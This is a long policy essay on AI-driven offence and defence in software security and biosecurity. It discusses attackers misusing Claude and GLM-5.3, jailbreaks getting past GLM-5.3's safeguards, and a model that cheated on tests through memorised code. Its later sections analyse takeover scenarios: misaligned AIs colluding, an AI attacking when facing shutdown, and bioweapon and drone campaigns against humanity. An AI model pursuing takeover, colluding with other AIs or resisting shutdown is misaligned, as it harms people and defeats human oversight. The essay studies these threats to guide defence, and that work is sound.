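This drawback might be acceptable if safeguards kept attackers away from the best closed models, but they have not always done so. Lawfare reported that a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. A group called CyberXero used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a campaign that got into the administration pages of 429 websites and stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

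These cases show that some attackers get past the safeguards, but not how many others gave up or had to use a weaker model. Companies can reduce the burden on defenders by approving them quickly, as Anthropic aims to do at its lowest level of special access.

### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A company can search its private source code for vulnerabilities before it releases a program, while outside attackers usually have only the finished program. With open-source software, attackers can read the code too, but the developers can still search a new version before publishing it.

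Defenders also gain more from sharing than attackers do. Every user can install a patch that one developer publishes, but attackers who share an exploit raise the chance that somebody will notice it and fix the flaw.

Finally, defenders can change the system, for example by removing or rewriting a feature, while attackers have to work with whatever defenders have built.

But somebody has to pay for this work. In its announcement of the October patches, the PHP Foundation told organisations that depend on PHP what it needed from them to keep its security work going.

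### Why the advantage could change sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show how the same increase in effort can help attackers at first and defenders later. In their model, attackers and defenders both search a program for unknown flaws, and an attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found. The expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

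where N is the number of flaws in the program, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured by how many flaws each would find. The first part is the number the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender misses.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender put in the same effort. The second column of the table follows from the formula. The other two extend the model to cover the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw and the effect of the defender patching only half of the flaws it finds.

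| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, if the defender patches all it finds | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws, if the defender patches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 5 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender misses so few that the number the attacker can exploit falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion, where the defending army leaves gaps along its border until it is large enough to cover the whole line.

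If one flaw is enough for an attack, the defender has to find nearly all of them. If there are ten flaws and each side finds nine, the attacker still has a 90% chance of having found the one the defender missed. And if the defender patches only half of what it finds, more searching never helps it. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

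The basic model assumes that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show in their appendix. That could happen if both sides use the same AI, or if the attacker has a weaker model that finds few flaws the defender's model would miss. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in July, according to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. But this overlap protects only users who have installed the patches.

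The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. To win in the long run, defenders would have to find most of the flaws and find them faster than new ones appear. Nobody knows how close they are to doing this.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped test the model during the delay. Z.ai then released it under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

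GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). GLM-5.2 had held that position in June, but CAISI then found it weaker than Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The lead therefore changed twice in about three months.

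In an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues warned that GLM-5.3 would significantly increase what attackers can do. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of Anthropic's protected models. They accepted that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3 too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

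Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had become open-weight in April, with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger. At the time, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

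A month or so is a short test, because investigators may need longer than that to reconstruct an attack. A criminal who runs a model privately also leaves no record with an AI company. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against an immediate collapse of security, but weak evidence that attackers weren't using the model.

Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws. He wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit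 the site.

Both sides accept that the model helps attackers and expect it to help defenders too. They disagree mainly about how much damage attackers can do before defenders catch up.

### What happened in "Black October"

Some commentators called the wave of disclosures "Black October". It included both real attacks and newly announced flaws, which defenders may have found first. Le Fil IA reported that GitLab, a service where companies store their code, disclosed a flaw that had been in its software since 2014 and had the highest possible severity score. A disclosure like this doesn't mean that anyone had used the flaw.

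AI helped in several of the attacks, including the one on the 25 servers, the Storm-0940 campaign, the ransomware campaign and the theft of the Ukrainian records. There were also signs that AI agents helped somebody use PHP2Shell to reach password data and login secrets at a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). People chose the targets or supervised the work in at least some of these cases, which fits Lawfare's assessment that open-weight models speed up expert attackers but can't yet run whole campaigns on request.

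For other incidents, a link to AI would be a guess. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft worth billions of dollars. Lambert, who mentioned the case, cautioned that cryptocurrency companies had been losing money to hackers for years. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that AI was involved. The attacks are also different from the break-ins that AI agents carried out by accident during their developers' tests.

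The known damage was mostly stolen data, lost money and a lot of urgent work, and didn't include a long failure of public services such as electricity or water. Lambert thought the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins. He thought this was why there had been no major damage, and expected that luck to end eventually.

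### Are attackers using more flaws?

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers are known to have used about 1.4% of the recorded vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

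The stable share is some evidence against the claim that AI makes every flaw easier to exploit. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while 1.4% of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700, so defenders may face twice as many flaws in active use. The share also doesn't measure how much harm each flaw caused. PHP2Shell counts as two flaws, however many servers attackers use it on.

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. This is a hopeful sign for AI-assisted searching, since it suggests that publishing these flaws hasn't given attackers many new means of attack. But two cases are too few to be sure that the rate is lower, and attackers may not have had much time to use the newest flaws.

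### One release can reach millions

Biological attackers could have a larger advantage, because a pathogen can spread without further work from the person who released it. Defenders have to make and deliver every vaccine dose, whereas a software update can install automatically.

They don't have to reach everyone. If a vaccine blocks transmission completely, an outbreak shrinks once more than

1 − 1/R

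of people are immune, where R is the reproduction number. That is two thirds of people when R is 3, and 92–94% for measles. But two thirds of the world's population is still more than five billion people.

Attackers' other advantages are weaker in biology. A failed login sets a hacker back less than a second, while a failed laboratory experiment can take weeks and may infect the person doing it. Attackers also need equipment, materials and practical skill, and some suppliers check their orders. An AI that gives good written answers may still be little help to someone who has never done laboratory work.

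*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI or a group that had only the internet, and gave both groups the same tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

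So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A later analysis of the same data estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI made success less likely. The models were from mid-2025, and the trial didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may be better able to use its advice.

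Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, and their software model doesn't apply directly to them because a program has a limited number of flaws, while there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine against each one. But pathogens reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, touch and insects. If defenders protected those routes, for example with cleaner air, they could eventually gain the advantage in biology too.

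### Which arguments the evidence supports

For software, the evidence best supports the argument about patches. Attackers used PHP2Shell within two days, while organisations often take weeks to install a fix. The argument about permission is also strong for small organisations with old systems, but much weaker for a large company that can change its own servers in a day. Needing only one flaw helps attackers most where nobody is watching for intruders, and their tolerance for errors helps mainly in mass attacks.

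The case against safeguards is less clear. Safeguards slow some defenders down, and criminals have misused protected models, but nobody has measured how many attacks safeguards prevent. The attacks of 2026 show that AI already helps skilled attackers, but they don't show that attackers gain more than defenders overall, because nobody can count the attacks that AI-written patches have stopped.

Past epidemics spread across the world while vaccines reached poor countries late, which is good evidence that protecting a population is harder than releasing a pathogen. There is much less evidence that AI has made it easier to start an epidemic. The urgent job in software is therefore to install fixes faster, while in biology it is to build protection before attackers gain the ability to start an epidemic, because there may be no small attacks first to show that defenders are behind.

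## Whether there is enough time

Defenders face two deadlines. The first is when criminals and hostile governments get the AI that defenders are using now. The second is superintelligence, when AI becomes much stronger than anything people can reliably check or control.

If defenders miss the attackers' deadline, more attacks will succeed, but defenders can keep working afterwards. This deadline also recurs, because each stronger closed model gives defenders a new head start that lasts until an open-weight model matches it. If defenders miss the superintelligence deadline, nobody might be able to finish the work afterwards.

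### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing provides one measurement of how long a head start lasts. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, on 14 August, and Cornelißen reports that the weights have been downloadable since 28 August. The head start therefore lasted 143 days, or a little under five months.

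Other comparisons give somewhat different results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, the previous version, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on multi-stage attacks, and that the results followed a progression the firm had first seen with GPT-5.2.

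| What the test measured | Closed model | Comparable open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI and CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
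| Multi-stage attacks (Irregular) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Up to about 8 months |

Open-weight models seem to catch up later on long attacks than on single exploits. Some tests may also overstate their abilities. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker searching a company's private code wouldn't have that advantage.

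Some downloadable models are too large to run on an ordinary laptop, but a criminal can rent a large enough computer at a low price. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to Cornelißen. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched.

The 143 days gave a typical organisation time to fix a flaw before GLM-5.3 came out if the flaw was reported by 2 July, since a patch takes about 14 days to write and 43 to install, or 57 in total. But most of the flaws were not fixed nearly that quickly, and by early September open-source maintainers had patched only 421 of those Anthropic had found.

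Defenders shouldn't count on a longer head start next time. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should shift effort from keeping such models away from attackers to securing their own systems.

### When much stronger AI might arrive

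Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. A simple model that Thomas Kwa of METR described in February 2026 predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its respondents had not seen the progress made since then.

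The early date in the forum post is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because part of the recent acceleration came from increasing the computing power used for one kind of training, which can't keep growing so quickly.

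Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress in software. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the year. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it measures how much of the company's own research its agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks they completed without human help rose quickly:

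| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate on the shorter tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which means the odds of success nearly tripled. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete 90% of such tasks by early 2028. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, though, and success varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Completing a four-hour task is also much easier than choosing which research to do over the next year.

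The arrival of superintelligence may also become harder to predict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Cost is one likely difficulty. Calibrating a test of 100 tasks that each take an expert 40 hours means paying for 4,000 hours of expert work, and the test may be too easy for the next model.

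### How long each job takes

The times below run from the start of a job until people have the protection. The figures for ventilation, procurement and checking a rewrite are rough estimates, and the others come mostly from past cases.

| Job | Time until the protection is in use | Slowest part | Possible within 143 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a flaw | About 57 days | Installing the patch | Usually, if the maintainer acts at once |
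| Rewrite code in a memory-safe language | Months for one component; five years planned for 100 million lines | Checking the new code and moving users to it | Only for small components |
| Build a pathogen-detection network | Nearly six years for the US wastewater system to reach about 1,300 sites | Funding, and recruiting sites and laboratories | No, but an existing network can add sites |
| Develop a new vaccine | 327 days to the first approval in 2020, nearly two years to nine billion doses | Efficacy trials, then manufacturing and delivery | Not yet |
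| Improve a building's ventilation | Under an hour for a portable filter; one to three years for new ducts and fans | Getting the money and a contractor | Only with portable equipment |
| Buy a new system for a government agency | One to two years, or longer if nobody budgeted for it | Budgeting and security approval | Rarely |

US agencies usually begin planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers. An official who decides in December 2026 that an agency needs a new system may therefore have to wait until October 2028 for the money, unless Congress provides it sooner or the agency moves it from something else.

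A head start like Glasswing's is reliably long enough only for patches and portable equipment. The other jobs have to begin before anyone knows which model will cause the danger.

### Why more AI labour doesn't shorten everything

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation helps only as much as the remaining part allows. The same rule, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job:

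speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share.

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days of the work 20 times faster. Those 80 days become 4, but the other 20 days stay the same. The job now takes 24 days, so it is about 4.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would take 20 days, so it could never be more than 5 times faster.

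The possible speedup is much lower for patching a flaw. Writing and releasing the patch takes 14 of the 57 days, or about a quarter. If AI did this 20 times faster, the total would fall only to about 44 days, a 1.3-fold speedup. Installation is the limiting step, at 43 days. Halving that would cut the total to 35.5 days, even if writing and releasing the patch took as long as before. A software company that wants to protect its customers sooner should therefore use AI to test updates against the customers' own systems before using it to write patches faster.

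More AI labour can lengthen the queue of work for people to check. Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* cites an experiment in which AI produced 759 crashes, and people checking them by hand confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. At half an hour each, the checks would take about 380 hours. Three times as many crashes would take three times as long to check, unless AI also did the checking.

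Amdahl's law also limits how much agents can speed up AI research, which may delay superintelligence. If half of a research project's time goes to experiments that wait for computing power, faster agents can at most double its speed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produces 3.1 times as much research. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

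But there is reason to expect the limits to hold back defence more than AI development. An AI company can buy more computing power and decide in a day to use a new agent. A health ministry can't spend money to speed up a trial that has to wait for participants to fall ill, or make thousands of school districts hire ventilation engineers at once.

### What has to start early

If AGI arrived in early 2029, as the three-year forecast implies, defenders would have a little over two years left. A three-year ventilation programme started now would finish too late, and an agency that needs two years to buy a system would have to begin almost immediately. If AGI arrived in 2032, there would be time for both, and for most of a five-year rewrite.

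Jobs with long delays that AI can't remove should therefore come first:

- Governments can fill stockpiles of reusable respirators while factories have spare capacity, and write cleaner air into the rules for new buildings and renovations.
- Vaccine developers can fill CEPI's vaccine library, and agree on trial plans and sites with regulators.
- Health agencies can recruit sampling sites, train laboratory staff and settle who acts on an alarm.
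- Agencies can sign contracts that let them replace one AI model with another, and get security clearances for outside experts.
- Owners of devices that can't receive updates can order replacements.

None of this needs an AI better than today's, and much of it needs no AI at all.

The main objection is that starting early can waste money. Respirators and medicines expire, and next year's AI may do a job for a tenth of the price. Waiting can also save time. Rewriting a program might take 24 months with today's tools but only four with tools that arrive in a year, so waiting would finish it in 16 months. If today's tools needed only 12 months, it would be better to start now. The decision also depends on the risk of attacks while the old code stays in use, so waiting is easier to justify for a program that strangers can't reach.

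Waiting for better AI rarely makes sense for work that depends on builders, regulators or volunteers, because a better model won't make them much faster. These measures are also useful even if superintelligence arrives late or never. For example, cleaner air in schools will reduce influenza.

### Slowing AI down for a few months

Defenders could also gain time if AI companies moved more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He wrote that people would have to use the time well.

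*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

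How much time this adds depends on how many models come before superintelligence. Suppose the last stretch would take a year, in six steps, with a company using its newest model to build a stronger one each time. Waiting 60 to 90 days at each step would add 12 to 18 months, which is long enough to develop and approve a vaccine. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than three months. Companies might respond by taking three bigger steps instead, which would halve the added time and make each jump in ability more dangerous.

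A slowdown can also shorten defenders' head start over attackers. If the law delayed an American model by 75 days and a foreign open-weight model came out on its original date, a lead of 143 days would shrink to 68. The lead would shrink less if the open-weight developer depended on imitating American models, because it would have to wait too. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports, but companies in China don't have to follow an American law.

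Congress has shown little sign yet of passing such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa later told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei seemed to want to continue at full speed. The six-week delay to Anthropic's own training is some evidence against this, though it is a small sacrifice.

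### Slowing AI down for a decade

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes much further and proposes a slowdown of about ten years. That would be enough time for almost every job in the table. The proposed rewrite of 100 million lines of code could be completed twice. Ventilation equipment typically lasts 15 to 20 years, so half to two thirds of buildings would have to replace theirs during the decade anyway, and could install better filters at little extra cost.

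Keeping such an agreement in force would be much harder than passing a law on waiting periods. Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. It offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. But training runs would be harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because from outside a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre.

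Falling training costs would make cheating easier every year. If costs fell tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies, a training run that costs $1 billion at the start would cost about $10,000 after a decade, and inspectors could not monitor everyone who has $10,000. The agreement would have to slow both the largest training runs and the research that makes training cheaper.

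Amodei considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. These objections are weaker against a slowdown than a stop, since AI would still improve and could help with medicine. Cotra's preference for small steps over ten or twenty years has the same advantage. But a longer agreement would have to last through more elections, wars and changes of leadership.

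### Signs that hardening is on schedule

A government that wants to know whether it is gaining on the deadlines needs measures that it can repeat. Several exist already:

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | A good sign would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks | 6–10 months in 2025 | 4–7 months in mid-2026 | A lag that stays longer than the time needed to patch and install |
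| Unpatched open-source flaws reported by Anthropic | About 1,500 in May | Nearly 4,500 in November | A falling number |
| Median time to fix flaws that attackers use | 32 days | 43 days | Under 30 days |
| SecureBio's usual time from sewage sample to alert | 7 days at best in March | 14 days in August | 3 days |
| Day on which a new vaccine enters an efficacy trial | Day 199 in 2020 | Day 199 in 2026 | Well before day 100 |

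None of these has clearly improved. The rise in unpatched flaws is partly a sign of success, since AI has to find flaws before anyone can fix them. The sewage figures compare a record time with a typical one, so they don't show that SecureBio became slower.

Over a similar period, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish alone doubled. On these measures, hardening is behind schedule.

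Some of the most useful numbers are missing, such as the share of AI labour that companies reserve for protective work and the time that government agencies take to act on a warning. Clean air is easier to measure. Inspectors could visit 400 randomly chosen schools each year and estimate the share with enough clean air to within about five percentage points.

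## What hardening could achieve against a superintelligence

Even if defenders finished every job in time, they might not stop an AI far more capable than they are. The most detailed public argument about this concerns AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, misaligned American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a single system, Consensus-1, which nearly everyone trusts. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 silently infects almost everybody with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

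Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027*. He asked whether a hostile superintelligence would win, leaving aside whether superintelligence will arrive so soon or be hostile. His main objection is that the scenario lets one AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that people with such technology could also protect themselves far better than we can today.

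### Disease, hacking and persuasion

The scenario's weapon has to infect almost everyone before anybody notices. Buterin thinks widespread, rapid sequencing of viruses would make that very unlikely, even if the attacker combined several pathogens. He also points to the measures he thinks could cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. He admits these defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), but he doubts either could bring a sudden, complete victory.

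Detection can come fairly late and still spoil an attack that needs to infect nearly everyone. SecureBio's planned system might detect a virus that sheds like influenza only after about 2% of the monitored population had caught it. That is late for stopping an ordinary epidemic, but the attacker would still have most people left to infect. The alarm would be useless if the attacker's AI ran the laboratory, or if officials didn't believe it.

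Buterin claims that software security ultimately favours defence, because developers with good enough AI will find all the important bugs before they release a program. He expects bugs to persist where people can't say exactly what they want, or don't care much about security, but not in the systems that keep people alive. One piece of his evidence, a trend in bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, is weak. The better argument is that a correct proof that a program is secure holds however clever the attacker is, although it protects only against attacks that its assumptions cover.

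He concedes that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs. But he says that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than assumed in the scenario. This argument shows only that the copies could write secure code, and misaligned AIs might keep that code for themselves.

Buterin wants people to resist persuasion using AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less capable. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. Giving everyone a loyal AI would take years, so Buterin would start with politicians, civil servants and the programmers whose decisions matter most.

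For these defences to work, Buterin says, three conditions have to hold:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

### Deterring an attack that would probably fail

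Buterin doesn't expect people to win a biological war against a superintelligence cleanly. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. It would attack only if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > S

where p is its chance of winning, W is the value it places on winning, L the value of losing and S the value of carrying on peacefully.

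Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0 and its present position is worth 80. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 80%. If people are about to shut the AI down, so that not attacking is worth only 5, a 6% chance is enough. Hardening therefore deters an AI much better when it has a lot to lose, and it is most likely to have little to lose just after people discover that it is misaligned.

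*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, shows how this might work. Two misaligned AIs have weapons in several countries but can't get into anyone's nuclear command systems. They put their chance of taking over at 10%, so they settle for a deal with the United States and its aligned AI. The deal gives them three quarters of the universe beyond Earth, which is worth far more to them than a 10% chance of everything. People survive but lose a great deal. The scenario is fiction rather than evidence, and Kokotajlo called its events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

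### If all the best AIs are misaligned

In a point-by-point reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, and that any particular attack could fail if a rival with an aligned superintelligence had prepared for it. But the scenario has no such rival. Nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can supply the loyal helpers Buterin wants to put on people's devices. The leading companies have also bought, joined or crushed their competitors, so misaligned AIs do nearly all the inventing.

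This is a strong objection to Buterin's plan as a whole, because advanced defences need somebody trustworthy to design them, but it is much weaker against simple defences. A filter installed in 2027 keeps working in 2030 whatever the strongest AI's goals are, unless the AI has it removed.

Kokotajlo also argued that defences might prevent a sudden, decisive strike but still not win the war that follows. France, for example, could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers, but it would then have to beat an army of robots and drones built in both the United States and China. He compared the problem to murder, which societies control mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned.

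### Whether a six-month lead is decisive

Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI built six months after a rival company's misaligned one would lose, because the misaligned AI would be stronger and could think of an attack the aligned one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months on its own.

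Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag might be tolerable, because a takeover and large physical defences would both take years. If an attacker needed 24 months to build its factories and robots, a defender that started six months later could spend 18 months building its own equipment before the attacker was ready.

Whether that is enough depends on how fast production grows. If it doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the attacker about 1.4 times as much equipment as the defender, which good defences might make up for. If it doubles every month, the attacker has 64 times as much. Davidson's argument works only for attacks that need a lot of equipment. An attack using a stolen password or a pathogen doesn't require two years of factory building, so defences against hacking and disease have to be in place before the attacker gains a lead.

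### A method nobody planned for

Abram Demski objected that Buterin had answered one plan at a time, first biology, then hacking, then persuasion. A superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can describe in advance. Another participant, Viliam, added that it could use several methods at once, for example poisoning the water while a virus spreads and sending drones after anyone who had prepared.

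Suppose there are ten ways to attack, and defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each one. If the results are independent, the defenders have a 35% chance of blocking all ten. An eleventh way that nobody has thought of would lower their chance of blocking every attack further.

The objection is hard to test, since any defence can fail against a method nobody can name. But even an unknown method has to reach people or machines. Clean air protects against pathogens nobody has imagined, and a water plant that staff can operate by hand can keep running after any kind of hack. Demski's point is therefore a good reason to choose defences that cover whole routes of attack, to keep supplies and backups for when they fail, and not to promise that they will be enough.

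### Whether societies would build defences in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, hadn't yet read Buterin's essay when he responded to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He also said that even after COVID-19, governments had neither shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, nor invested massively in fast defences.

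His first example was a fair test, because the harm was new and the defence seemed technically possible. The second was overstated, because the US government did order a suspension of federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, though this was five years after the pandemic began. People do sometimes build defences first, as Anthropic did when it started Project Glasswing before any open-weight model could match Mythos Preview. But open-source maintainers still haven't patched most of the flaws it reported to them, and no approved vaccine existed for Bundibugyo virus when the 2026 outbreak began. Yudkowsky seems right that societies usually act late and on too small a scale.

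### Deals between AIs

Having many AI developers would help less if their AIs worked together. Lukas Finnveden argued that if several superintelligences existed and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

Davidson asked why the AIs wouldn't make deals with people instead. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make the offer believable. AIs that were plotting to break the law and deceive people would have less reason to trust one another's promises. If ten AIs were plotting and each had an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one would inform is about 40%. It would be much lower if similar training led them all to the same decision.

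Finnveden supported trying such deals but didn't expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even to save themselves. Davidson replied that some AIs might accept much less, and that a few people could make a smaller offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden also expected that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

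The exchange suggests that hardening should include using different AIs to guard different systems and giving each AI a safe way to report a plot. Using models from ten suppliers offers little protection if all ten models would join the plot.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

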